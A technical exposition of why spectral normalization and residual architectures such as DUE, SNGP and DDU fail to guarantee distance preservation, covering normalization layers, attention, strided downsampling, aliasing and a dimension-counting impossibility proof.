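DUE extends spectral normalization to batch normalization. It computes the largest scaling factor |sᵢ| from the running variance and, if this exceeds the coefficient, divides every γ in the layer by the same number so that the largest factor equals the coefficient. Because the running variance fluctuates between batches and can make training unstable, DUE averages it over a longer period, with a momentum of 0.99.

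If spectral normalization shrinks the first convolution, the next batch normalization can compensate only until its scaling factor reaches the cap. Apart from errors in the estimated convolution norms, every layer of the branch then has a known upper bound on how much it can stretch distances, and so does the whole network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say only that this step gives an upper bound.

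The lower bound on distances holds only if α is below 1. DUE uses a coefficient of about 3 for its image networks, which van Amersfoort and colleagues chose as the lowest value that still gave good accuracy. Each branch has two convolutions and two batch normalizations, so the upper bound on α is 3⁴ = 81, and the theorem gives no lower bound. A block can then stretch distances by a factor of up to 82, and twelve blocks by up to about 10²³. A coefficient of 0.95 on all four layers would keep α below 0.82 and preserve at least 18 percent of a distance per block.

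Networks may not train with a much lower ceiling. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports that models tended to diverge or never started to learn when every batch normalization was scaled to a Lipschitz constant of 1. The paper instead gives each layer a learnable ceiling and penalizes high ceilings during training. Its aim is low curvature, meaning that the network's gradient changes slowly as the input changes. A learned ceiling does not guarantee a branch constant below 1.

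There are two ways to impose such a ceiling, and their effects differ on the main path. Suppose two channels have factors of 12 and 1, and the ceiling is 3. Dividing the whole layer by 4 gives 3 and 0.25, whereas raising only the first channel's standard deviation gives 3 and 1. Both satisfy the ceiling, but dividing the whole layer also reduces the lower bound by a factor of 4. The 2022 paper treats the two methods as equivalent.

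Bounding the convolution and its batch normalization together is more accurate than multiplying their separate Lipschitz constants. For example, suppose a convolution has two filters that respond to different parts of the input, with norms of 0.95 and 0.05, and batch normalization multiplies their outputs by 1 and 12. The product of the separate constants is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4. But the combined map stretches by at most 0.95 in one channel and 0.6 in the other, so its true constant is 0.95. Trained networks are likely to have small filter norms paired with large factors, because a filter with a weak output has a small variance and therefore a large factor.

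*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) computes this combined constant by running power iteration through both layers at once. Because the variance depends on the input during training, the paper uses the test-time formula during training as well, and reports that it still regularized the network effectively. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) also works on the combined map. It lowers only the singular values that exceed the ceiling, whereas spectral normalization shrinks all of them in proportion. In a pre-activation block, either method would handle the first convolution together with the batch normalization after it. The batch normalization at the start of the branch would still need its own cap, because a ReLU separates it from the first convolution.

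### Exponential growth in training mode

Batch normalization's Lipschitz constant is harder to bound when the layer uses the statistics of the current batch. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand et al., 2026) proves that the input Lipschitz constant of a network with such layers can grow exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix stretches any vector.

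The input is a whole batch, written as a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies this matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, and then divides every column by its length. The network has no activation function, and the basic version does not subtract the mean. For any depth m, some choice of orthogonal weights gives the network a Lipschitz constant of at least C·e^(am), where C and a are positive and do not depend on m.

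The proof compares two batches, X and Y, that start very close together. Y is rank-deficient, meaning that across the batch one feature is an exact linear combination of the others. X has a tiny component in the direction that Y lacks. The weights mix the columns of X so that each normalization spreads their directions more evenly, until the columns are nearly perpendicular. Y stays rank-deficient because each layer only multiplies it by invertible matrices. A rank-deficient matrix cannot be close to one with nearly perpendicular columns of length 1, so the two outputs end up at least a fixed distance apart. In a deeper network, the batches can start closer together and still end up that far apart.

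An example with two features shows the amplification. The first column has length 1 in both batches. The second column is zero in Y, and in X it has length 10⁻¹⁰ and is perpendicular to the first. The weights are the identity matrix, and each layer divides a column of length ℓ by √(ℓ² + ε), with ε = 10⁻⁵. Over four layers, the second column of X grows from 10⁻¹⁰ to 3 × 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁵, 0.003 and then 0.71, while that of Y stays at zero, so the distance between the batches grows from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 0.7.

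The theorem omits the constant ε, which matters here. Without ε, even a single layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it stretches any nonzero column, however short, to length 1. With ε, one layer can amplify a difference by at most 1/√ε, or about 316, so greater amplification requires more than one layer.

An appendix extends the result to normalization with mean subtraction and to ReLU networks. The ReLU version adds a shift of 2 to every channel, which makes all values positive, so the ReLU never changes anything. This version therefore does not cover networks whose ReLUs set values to zero.

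The growth is also a worst case. In simulations by Soleymani and colleagues, the distance between the constructed batches grew exponentially with depth, as predicted, but for random pairs of nearby batches the amplification hardly changed with depth, even at the 95th percentile.

Soleymani and colleagues treated each image as a matrix of pixel values, which is close to low rank for natural images. They predicted that noise which adds new directions to an image would harm classifiers more than equally strong noise within its existing directions. One kind of noise they tested changed only the matrix's singular values. The other kinds changed each pixel independently or added random offsets to whole rows or columns. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet56 with batch normalization tolerated the singular-value noise much better than the other kinds, as did small networks, in general, on images of handwritten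 digits and clothing.

The small networks with batch normalization often stayed accurate at very low noise but then lost accuracy more abruptly than the versions without it, most of which declined gradually. This suggests that batch normalization affects robustness to noise, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism in the proof, because the theorem is about the rank of a batch, with one row per example, and the experiments change the rank of a single image. Row and column offsets also did considerable damage, although they often left the rank measures unchanged or lowered them.

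The theorem does not apply at test time, because the statistics no longer depend on the input. Each batch normalization is then a fixed map with the factors sᵢ, and changing one image cannot affect the features of another. The Lipschitz constant can still be very large if large factors multiply over many layers, but these factors are known once the network is trained. If a channel was almost constant on the training data, its factor approaches |γ|/√ε, which is about 316 for γ = 1. An unfamiliar image that activates this channel has its activation amplified by the full factor.

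Than appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that normalization reduces the Lipschitz constant exponentially with the number of normalization layers. The results differ because Than assumes activations with a large variance, where a standard deviation of 10 gives a factor of 0.1, while Soleymani and colleagues use directions with almost no variance. Neither result helps the lower bound. In a network without shortcuts, ten layers with a factor of 0.1 in every channel would shrink all distances by a factor of 10¹⁰.

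### Layer normalization

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers, usually use layer normalization instead of batch normalization. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. For each token, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, both in training and at test time.

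With frozen statistics, batch normalization loses information only in channels where γ is zero. Layer normalization always loses the mean and the scale. It maps (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) to the same output, about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and the output for (10, 20, 30) is also the same except for the effect of ε. The layer's lower bound is therefore exactly zero, whatever its weights.

Than shows that layer normalization can stretch small differences by at most 1/√(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the token's entries. This gives a global upper bound of 1/√ε, again about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. The factor is below 1 for tokens with a standard deviation above 1, but spectral normalization does not keep tokens in that range.

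The effect of layer normalization, like that of batch normalization, depends on where it is applied. Many transformers apply it at the start of each branch, so the shortcut still carries the mean and scale, but applying it on the main path removes both. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) adapted SNGP to a vision transformer and applied layer normalization to the features just before the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process then gives practically the same variance to two feature vectors that differ only in mean or scale. The normalization removes only two of the 768 feature dimensions, but the length of a feature vector may well help to distinguish unfamiliar images.

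### Dot-product attention

Attention is the transformer layer that lets tokens exchange information. For each token, it computes dot products with every token, turns these into positive weights that sum to 1, and outputs the average of the tokens under those weights. Weight matrices transform the tokens before the dot products and before the averaging. Mühlematter and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Kim and colleagues that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant.

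Dot-product self-attention can stretch a small change in a token by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose the tokens are the one-dimensional values 0, t and −t, and all the weight matrices equal 1. The first token has a dot product of 0 with each of the three, so its attention weights are all 1/3 and its output is 0. If it moves slightly from 0 to h, its dot products with the other two become ht and −ht, which shifts attention weight from −t to t. The output changes by about (1 + 2t²)/3 times h, a factor of 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Spectral normalization cannot prevent this, because the weight matrices already have norm 1 and the stretching comes from multiplying tokens by each other.

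Layer normalization before attention keeps the tokens bounded, and the combination has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that constant can still be large. In a vision transformer with 768 numbers per token and attention heads of size 64, a normalized token has a length of about √768. With weight matrices of norm 1 and the usual division of the dot products by √64, the same kind of calculation gives a stretch factor of up to 96, while the theorem requires a factor α below 1.

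Mühlematter and colleagues applied SNGP with c = 0.95 to a pretrained vision transformer and trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It classified 32.2 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 76.6 percent for the ordinary transformer. They attribute this to attention's lack of a Lipschitz bound, but a more likely cause is that forcing pretrained weights down to a norm of 0.95 destroys much of what the network has learned. The ordinary transformer uses the same kind of attention and trains well, and normalizing only the layers outside attention gave similarly poor results.

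Replacing the attention layer did not solve the accuracy problem either. Mühlematter and colleagues tested two Lipschitz-constrained transformers on images of skin lesions. One used an attention layer from Kim and colleagues that has a finite Lipschitz constant and compares tokens by distance instead of dot product. It reached 74.1 percent accuracy, and the other, LRFormer, reached 74.3 percent. The ordinary transformer reached 84.1 percent.

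In *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026) leave the pretrained transformer unconstrained and replace its output layer with two spectrally normalized layers whose weights are random variables. They call the result a "bi-Lipschitz-constrained" vision transformer, but acknowledge that the normalization enforces only an upper bound, and only on the new layers. For the lower bound, they rely on the transformer, which is "assumed to be non-collapsing due to pre-training".

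Pretraining on many classes may well preserve more distinctions than training from scratch on the four to eight classes in their datasets. But it trains the network to separate the pretraining classes, so differences that don't help with this can still disappear. The new layers can also lose distances, because they have no shortcut, the ReLU between them discards negative values, and the last layer reduces each feature vector to one number per class.

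## Strided convolution, pooling and altered shortcuts

The residual blocks in the theorem return outputs the same size as their inputs, but image classifiers shrink their feature maps in stages to save computation. The layers that do this can map different inputs to the same output even when every norm estimate is correct and every branch is weak. Wide ResNet-28-10 halves the height and width of its feature maps twice. According to *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling* (2022), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, used for the larger ImageNet photographs, do so five times, four by strided convolution and one by max pooling.

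### Decimation

A convolution with stride 2 gives the same output as an ordinary convolution with the same kernel followed by discarding every second row and column. The discarding step is called decimation, which keeps every n-th sample of a feature map and drops the rest.

Pooling can also be split into an operation at every position followed by decimation. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, describes max pooling this way, where the operation takes the largest value in each window. For average pooling, the operation is a blur with equal weights.

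Two neighboring pixels are enough to show that none of these operations has a positive lower bound:

| Operation | One input | Another input | Output for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 convolution with weight 1, stride 2 | (3, 5) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Average pooling | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Max pooling | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |

A wider kernel covers the pixels that a 1×1 kernel skips, but it can still erase differences between inputs. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (¼, ½, ¼) with stride 2 uses every pixel, but away from the edges it maps both the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 and an all-zero signal to zeros.

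Pooling can lose differences between inputs before decimation, so Smith and colleagues are wrong to describe all common downsampling layers as distance-preserving operations followed by decimation. With a window of two pixels and circular padding, taking the maximum at every position maps (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) to the same output, and the blur maps (1, −1, 1, −1) to zeros. An ordinary convolution can also lose differences, because spectral normalization sets no positive lower bound on its smallest singular value.

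*LEAN* (2020), a paper on pruning networks, gives another way to split a convolution with stride 2. It divides the image into four smaller ones according to whether the row and column numbers are odd or even, then sums ordinary convolutions on the four parts. The division loses no information because it only rearranges c channels into 4c channels at half the height and width. The convolution must lose information when it maps those 4c channels to fewer.

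When a ResNet halves the height and width of a feature map with c channels, it usually outputs 2c channels. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015), which introduced ResNets, uses this doubling to keep the computation per layer constant. The output has half as many numbers as the input, so the strided convolution erases at least half of the input's dimensions. Pooling over 2×2 windows keeps c channels and leaves only a quarter of the numbers.

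### Aliasing and the Nyquist limit

Which differences does decimation erase? Take two waves sampled at eight positions, one completing a single cycle and the other three:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fast wave | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

The distance between them is 2.83. Keeping only positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 turns both into (1, 0, −1, 0), so the distance becomes zero. This effect, in which a high frequency becomes indistinguishable from a lower one, is called aliasing.

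The Nyquist limit is half the sampling rate. Decimation by 2 keeps one sample for every two original positions, so the limit is a quarter of a cycle per original position. The slow wave, at an eighth of a cycle per position, is below the limit, and the fast wave, at three eighths, is above it. The Nyquist–Shannon theorem guarantees exact reconstruction of a signal with no content at or above the limit, so two different signals that both meet this condition never produce the same samples.

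Decimation can erase a low-frequency difference between two signals unless a filter removes high frequencies first. Smith and colleagues assume such a filter when they say that two signals with different content below the limit stay distinguishable. Without it, the claim fails for the two waves above, because only one has content below the limit but both produce the same samples. The filter therefore matters for their theorem on low-frequency distances.

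### How much distance pooling leaves

Average pooling also shrinks the differences it keeps. Suppose two inputs differ by d = (d₁, …, dₛ) across the s positions of a window. Their averages differ by (d₁ + … + dₛ)/s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most √s |d|, so the averages differ by at most |d|/√s, with equality when all the dᵢ are the same. The operator norm is therefore 1/√s, a result also found in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) and *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022). For a 2×2 window, the norm is ½.

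If the windows do not overlap, the layer scales every difference that is constant within each window by exactly 1/√s and erases every difference that averages to zero in each window. Any other difference is a sum of these two kinds. Multiplying the output by √s would undo the shrinking, but no operation on the output can recover the erased part.

Decimation has an operator norm of 1, and max pooling over non-overlapping windows has a Lipschitz constant of 1, according to *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016). That makes them look gentler than average pooling. For decimation, the comparison depends on where in a 2×2 block the two inputs differ:

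| Difference within the block | Distance left if only the top-left pixel is kept | Distance left after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all four pixels | ½ | ½ |
| Top-left pixel only | all | ¼ |
| Bottom-right pixel only | none | ¼ |
| Checkerboard of +1 and −1 | ½ | none |

For smooth differences the two are equally good.

Max pooling with overlapping windows can stretch distances. The ImageNet ResNets use 3×3 windows that move two pixels at a time, so a pixel lies in up to four of them. If an image is black except for one bright pixel, that pixel can set four outputs to its value, which doubles the Euclidean distance between that image and an all-black one.

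### When the shortcut is not the identity

A block that changes the resolution or the number of channels applies a matrix S on its shortcut, so it computes f(x) = Sx + g(x). If σ is the smallest factor by which S multiplies any input difference, and the branch has Lipschitz constant at most α, the triangle inequality gives

(σ − α) |x − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (‖S‖ + α) |x − y|.

Here σ is the smallest singular value of S, taken to be zero if S maps any nonzero difference to zero. When S is the identity, σ and ‖S‖ are both 1, and the bounds reduce to the usual ones.

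He et al. proposed two stride-2 shortcuts for a change of resolution. One keeps x as it is and fills the new channels with zeros, and the other, now the default, applies a 1×1 convolution. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (July 2026) still describes a strided convolution as the typical choice.

A 1×1 window that moves two pixels at a time skips three of every four positions. If x and y differ only at those positions, then Sx = Sy, so σ = 0 and the lower bound is −α. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (Duta, Liu and colleagues, 2020) criticizes this shortcut for skipping 75 percent of the activations with no meaningful criterion for which ones to keep. In the first block of group 2 of Wide ResNet-28-10, the input has 163,840 numbers, and the shortcut computes its 81,920 outputs from only 40,960 of them.

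Differences at the skipped positions can reach the output only through the branch, so spectral normalization works against distance preservation there. A small α stops the branch from canceling the shortcut, but it also weakens the only path for three quarters of the input. With α = 0.90, the branch passes on at most 90 percent of such a difference, and it may pass on nothing. For example, a ReLU comes before the strided convolution in the branch, so changing a skipped pixel has no effect on the block's output if the pixel's normalized value stays below zero.

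In the original ResNet-50, three quarters of the input to a downsampling block have no influence on its output. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the branch also begins with a 1×1 convolution of stride 2, so it skips the same positions as the shortcut. The paper's ResNet-B variant moves the stride to the branch's 3×3 convolution, which covers every pixel.

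A shortcut that only changes the width can also break the lower bound. In group 1 of Wide ResNet-28-10, a 1×1 convolution with stride 1 expands 16 channels to 160. The output has enough dimensions to preserve every difference, but a 160 × 16 matrix of standard normal entries has singular values between roughly √160 − √16 ≈ 8.6 and √160 + √16 ≈ 16.6. If the matrix is scaled to a norm of 0.95, its smallest singular value is about 0.49. The lower bound then holds only for α below 0.49, whereas c = 0.95 allows α up to 0.90. Training can also reduce the smallest singular value further.

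### The stem and the ReLU after the addition

The stem has no shortcut, so S = 0 and the formula again gives a lower bound of −α. Any positive bound must come from the stem's own convolution. In Wide ResNet-28-10, that convolution expands 3 channels to 16, so it can preserve all the information in the image but is not guaranteed to. If each filter's weights sum to zero in every color channel, as in a simple edge detector, the stem gives all uniformly colored images the same output, except near the border.

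The ImageNet stem loses information in more ways. It consists of a 7×7 convolution with stride 2 and 64 output channels, batch normalization, a ReLU and 3×3 max pooling with stride 2. The ReLU removes all differences between negative responses, and max pooling removes changes to any value that stays below the maximum of every window containing it. A shortage of dimensions does not force this collapse, because the stem turns the 150,528 numbers in a 224×224 photograph into 200,704.

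He et al. also put a ReLU after each addition, so the block computes ReLU(x + g(x)). This removes the lower bound on distances, however small the branch's Lipschitz constant is. For example, if g(x) = −0.5x − 1 for a scalar x, the branch has Lipschitz constant 0.5, and the theorem guarantees that at least half of every distance is preserved before the ReLU. But x + g(x) = 0.5x − 1 is negative for every x below 2, so the block outputs zero for all of them. The constant −1 is a bias, which spectral normalization does not restrict. The problem remains when a preceding ReLU makes the inputs non-negative, because 0 and 1 still give the same output.

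ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks, each with a ReLU on the main path. Duta and colleagues think these ReLUs are most harmful early in training, because the network may later learn to produce positive sums, which a ReLU leaves unchanged. The pre-activation order in Wide ResNet moves most of these ReLUs into the branches.

### Average-pooled shortcuts and leaky ReLU

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues change the residual block to reduce these losses. They replace the strided 1×1 convolution on the shortcut with strided average pooling, and the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. They describe the changes as a way to encourage sensitivity to the input without sacrificing accuracy.

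With average pooling, every pixel affects the shortcut, so a change to any single pixel passes through at a quarter of its size. The strided convolution would discard three out of four such changes. But the pooled shortcut still has σ = 0, because it erases the checkerboard and every other difference that averages to zero in each window. It keeps no more dimensions per channel than the strided convolution. It also halves the smooth differences that it keeps, so their lower bound is ½ − α, which is positive only for α below ½. Doubling the pooled values would raise this bound to 1 − α. However, DDU uses a coefficient of 3, which doesn't guarantee that α is below either ½ or 1.

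Leaky ReLU has a lower bound of 0.01. Placed after the addition, it gives a block with an identity shortcut a lower bound of 0.01 × (1 − α). That rules out exact collapse, but the factor of 0.01 compounds and, in the worst case, contributes 10⁻³² over 16 blocks. In practice, Leaky ReLU probably helps because small negative activations still have some effect on the features.

Duta and colleagues use 3×3 max pooling with stride 2 in the shortcut, followed by a 1×1 convolution with stride 1. They argue that max pooling considers all the activations and picks the strongest. But it outputs only the largest value in each window, so the shortcut loses small changes to values that are not the largest in any window. Their full redesign of ResNet-50, which also rearranges the ReLUs and normalization layers, improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.19 points in one setting. This gain in classification accuracy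 is little evidence that the network preserves distances.

### Blurring before decimation

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to blur a signal before decimating it. Zhang's BlurPool applies this to networks. Max pooling becomes a maximum taken at every position, followed by a blur and then decimation. A strided convolution becomes a stride-1 convolution and a ReLU, followed by the same two steps.

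One of Zhang's filters has weights (¼, ½, ¼). With circular padding, it multiplies the slow wave from the earlier example by 0.85 and the fast wave by 0.15. Decimation then produces (0.85, 0, −0.85, 0) and (0.15, 0, −0.15, 0), which are a distance of 1.0 apart, whereas decimation without blurring made the two waves identical.

It has also merged two others, a slow wave of amplitude 0.15 and a fast wave of amplitude 0.85, which now both become about (0.12, 0, −0.12, 0). Smith and colleagues explain that some pair must always collapse because any linear map from n numbers to n/2 erases at least n/2 dimensions, with or without a blur. Blurring changes which dimensions are erased. An ideal filter would erase exactly the frequencies above the limit and leave the lower ones untouched, which makes the loss predictable. However, it requires a Fourier transform and tends to leave ripples around sharp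 edges in an image.

In their experiments, Smith and colleagues put BlurPool on the shortcuts and filled the additional channels with zeros. They call this shortcut an identity on low frequencies. That is only approximately true with a short filter, since the filter (¼, ½, ¼) already halves the amplitude of a wave at the Nyquist limit.

Zhang wanted to make predictions more stable when an image shifts by a few pixels. In his example, max pooling turns the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 1), but after a shift of one pixel it gives (1, 1, 1, 1). With the blur, the outputs are (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), so the distance between the original and shifted outputs drops from 1.41 to 0.5. This is desirable if a shifted photograph counts as equally familiar, but it makes the network worse at preserving pixel distance. On ImageNet, blurring raised the accuracy of ResNet50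 by 0.7 to 0.9 points and the consistency of its predictions under shifts by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Zhang left the first strided convolution unblurred because running it at full resolution would take a lot of computation, so aliasing can still occur there.

Blurring is also less reliable in a network than in a linear system, because ReLUs and max pooling can create new high frequencies. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that networks with blurring were stable for images similar to the training data. For atypical images, a one-pixel shift still changed the top prediction in up to 20 percent of cases. These are the images that matter for uncertainty estimation. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds a second blur before the maximum because of this unreliability, but describes that step as heuristic.

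### Rearranging pixels into channels

A layer can reduce the resolution and still preserve distances exactly if it discards nothing. In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) stack the four values of each 2×2 block of pixels as four channels at one position, so a feature map with c channels becomes one with 4c channels at half the height and width. This only rearranges the numbers, so every distance stays the same and all the singular values are 1. A residual block with this rearrangement as its shortcut again has a lower bound of 1 − α, if the branch also outputs 4c channels.

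*iUNets* (2020) generalizes the idea to downsampling with learned orthogonal matrices, which mix the values in a block while preserving lengths. One such matrix turns the four values of a block into twice their average and three differences between pixels. Average pooling is equivalent to applying this matrix, halving the first number and discarding the other three.

Keeping the dimension constant means that the number of channels quadruples at each downsampling step instead of doubling. *Reversible designs for extreme memory cost reduction of CNN training* (2019) gives the example of a network that starts with 32 channels and has 2,048 after three steps, at which point a single 3×3 convolution needs about 37 million weights. Wide ResNet-28-10 would go from 160 channels to 2,560 in two steps. One 3×3 convolution of that width has 59 million weights, more than the 36.5 million in the whole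 original network.

*No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling* avoids this growth by following the rearrangement with a convolution that reduces the number of channels, but that reduction brings the loss back. By the decomposition in *LEAN*, the two steps together are a strided convolution with a larger kernel. For example, rearranging and then applying a 3×3 kernel is equivalent to applying a 6×6 kernel with stride 2.

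Jacobsen and colleagues kept the full dimension and measured the cost on ImageNet. They compared two versions of i-RevNet with a ResNet and a RevNet, a residual network whose blocks are invertible but whose downsampling is not:

| Network | Downsampling | Weights | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | loses information | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | loses information | 28 million | 25.2% |
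| i-RevNet, input widened with zeros | lossless | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, constant dimension | lossless | 29 million | 26.7% |

Lossless downsampling therefore either required about six times as many weights or lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points. Training also took a third longer than for RevNet. Jacobsen and colleagues did little tuning, so more of it may narrow the accuracy gap.

However, lossless downsampling does not make i-RevNet preserve distances. Its blocks split the features into two halves and add a function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same function undoes this step, so the block is invertible even if the function has a very large Lipschitz constant. Invertibility keeps distinct inputs distinct, but the distance between them can still shrink almost to zero. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the inverse was very sensitive to small changes in a large subspace,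 so the network shrinks the corresponding image differences to almost nothing. Before classification, i-RevNet also averages each channel over all positions, which reduces the dimension that the earlier layers kept constant.

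## Feature vectors smaller than the input

Even a network that keeps every number through its downsampling layers, as i-RevNet does, usually ends in a feature vector much shorter than its input, which is enough to rule out the guarantee. Smith and colleagues prove that no map from n dimensions into m dimensions is bi-Lipschitz if m is smaller than n. The theorem holds for any layers, weights and coefficients, so no form of normalization can make such a map bi-Lipschitz. They do not present the theorem as new mathematics, because it follows from two known facts of analysis and topology, but they say earlier papers on these uncertainty methods had overlooked it.

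### The impossibility proof

A linear map with more inputs than outputs always sends some nonzero difference to zero, as decimation does. A nonlinear map can keep all inputs distinct, but only if its output jumps. For example, interleaving the digits of two decimals packs them into one number, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. Different pairs give different results, but if the second number is 0.5 and the first moves from 0.1999 to 0.2, the result moves from about 0.159 to 0.25. An upper bound on stretching rules out such jumps, so any map that satisfies it must send some different inputs to the same output.

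The proof assumes that a bi-Lipschitz map f from n dimensions into m exists, with m below n, and derives a contradiction:

1. The lower bound makes f injective, meaning that different inputs have different outputs. If x and y differ, then |f(x) − f(y)| is at least L1 |x − y|, which is above zero.
2. The upper bound makes f continuous.
3. Append n − m zeros to every output. The new map goes from n dimensions into n dimensions and is still injective and continuous.
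4. Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem now applies. If a map from an open set in n dimensions into n dimensions is continuous and injective, its outputs also form an open set. (An open set contains a small ball around each of its points.)
5. But every output ends in a zero. Changing that zero by any amount, however small, gives a point that is not an output, so the outputs contain no ball. This contradicts step 4.

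Limiting pixel values to a bounded range does not help, because the argument applies to any open set of inputs. Examples include the set of images whose pixel values all lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the set whose values all lie within 0.001 of those of one gray image.

Stored images are a more serious exception because there are only finitely many of them, and any map that keeps the points of a finite set distinct has some positive lower bound. For CIFAR-10 images and 640 features, however, counting shows that this bound must be very small relative to the upper bound. An image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images. With values scaled from 0 to 1, two different images are at least 1/255 apart, so their features must be at least L1/255 apart. Every image lies within 27.7 of a mid-gray image, so its features lie within 27.7 × L2 of the mid-gray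 image's features. A 640-dimensional ball of that radius has room for at most (1 + 14,134 × L2/L1)⁶⁴⁰ points with the required spacing. To fit all the images, L2 must be at least about 26 million times L1.

Collisions can't always be dismissed as harmless confusion between very similar images. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from the surface of a ball to a space with fewer dimensions than the ball gives some pair of opposite points the same output. The same is true of the surface of the box of permitted pixel values, where the point opposite an image is its photographic negative. So for every network with fewer features than pixel values, some image on the surface of the box has exactly the same features as its negative. At least one color value is 0 in one of these images and 1 in the other, so the distance between them is at least 1. This is a modest distance, since unrelated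 photographs are usually much farther apart.

### Steps that leave the features unchanged

Smith and colleagues also show how to find inputs that collapse. They use the Jacobian J, the matrix of the rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. For 640 features and 3,072 pixel values, J has 640 rows and 3,072 columns. Its null space, the set of directions t for which Jt = 0, therefore has at least 3,072 − 640 = 2,432 dimensions.

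A step of length ε in the Jacobian's null space has no first-order effect on the features, so they change only by an amount proportional to ε². The Jacobian changes slightly after each step, so the next step uses the new null space. A path of length C made of N equal steps changes the features by about N × (C/N)² = C²/N, times a constant. Increasing N makes this change as small as desired without shortening the path.

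The map f(u, v) = u² + v², which has two inputs and one output, shows the effect. The null direction at any point is perpendicular to the line from the origin, so a path that follows it circles the origin. By Pythagoras, each step of length ε increases the output by exactly ε². A path of length π starting from (1, 0) goes about halfway around and ends roughly 2 units from its start. The output changes by about 0.1 with 100 steps and about 0.001 with 10,000.

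The path must not double back, so Smith and colleagues assume that one can always choose a step that does not point against earlier ones. In this example, such steps exist for only a quarter of a turn, and a path of length 2π returns to its start. A long path therefore need not end far from its start, and Smith and colleagues do not establish how far from a given image the collapse extends.

For a network with ReLUs and frozen batch normalization, the second-order term disappears because the network divides the space of images into regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each one. A null-space step that stays inside a region therefore leaves the features exactly unchanged. This proves the theorem for these networks without Brouwer's result. It also gives a stronger conclusion. The abstract theorem shows only that some pair of inputs has identical features, but in these networks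 every training image that is not on a boundary between regions can be moved slightly in at least 2,432 independent directions without changing its features. An output layer that receives only the features must give the moved images the same prediction and uncertainty as the training image. The regions may be small, though, and Smith and colleagues used a search based on the constructive argument to look for more distant pairs.

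### Where Wide ResNet-28-10 runs out of dimensions

After the first group of Wide ResNet-28-10, the number of dimensions falls in three steps, from 163,840 to 81,920, then to 40,960, and finally to 640. Only the last step takes it below the input image's 3,072 dimensions.

The first two reductions in dimension are enough to break the layer-by-layer proof. A strided block has a lower bound of zero on its full input space, so the product of all the lower bounds is zero.

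But the strided block never receives most of the inputs in that space. Only 3,072 numbers vary from image to image, so the feature maps that images can produce form a set of at most 3,072 dimensions, and the block only needs to keep these apart. For example, the map (u, v) → u is not injective on the whole plane, but it keeps points on the diagonal u = v distinct and preserves 71 percent of every distance between them. If the inputs all lie on the vertical axis instead, the map sends them to the same point.

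A random linear map from 163,840 numbers to 81,920 almost surely keeps all reachable feature maps distinct. Its null space has 81,920 dimensions, and the set of differences between two reachable feature maps has at most 6,144 (3,072 for each image). These add up to 88,064, well below 163,840, so the two sets almost surely meet only at zero. The same argument applies to the second strided block. Trained strided blocks are not random linear maps, and their ReLUs and skipped pixels can still merge images, but the reduction in dimension does not make merging unavoidable.

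Global pooling maps 40,960 numbers to 640, fewer than the 3,072 in the original image, so the complete map from image to features cannot be injective, whatever the earlier layers do. Pooling discards 63 of the 64 dimensions in each channel. For example, a channel with a value of 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere becomes 1/64, wherever that position is.

For the pooled vector to have as many dimensions as the image, the last group would need 3,072 channels instead of 640. One 3×3 convolution of that width has 85 million weights, more than twice as many as the whole network. The extra channels would remove the dimensional obstacle but would not ensure that the network preserves distances.

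In the ImageNet networks, strided layers can force different inputs to share the same features. A 224×224 photograph has 150,528 numbers. The last group of ResNet-50 outputs 100,352 (2,048 channels of 7×7 positions), so the map is not injective even before pooling reduces them to 2,048. The second group of ResNet-18 also outputs 100,352 numbers.

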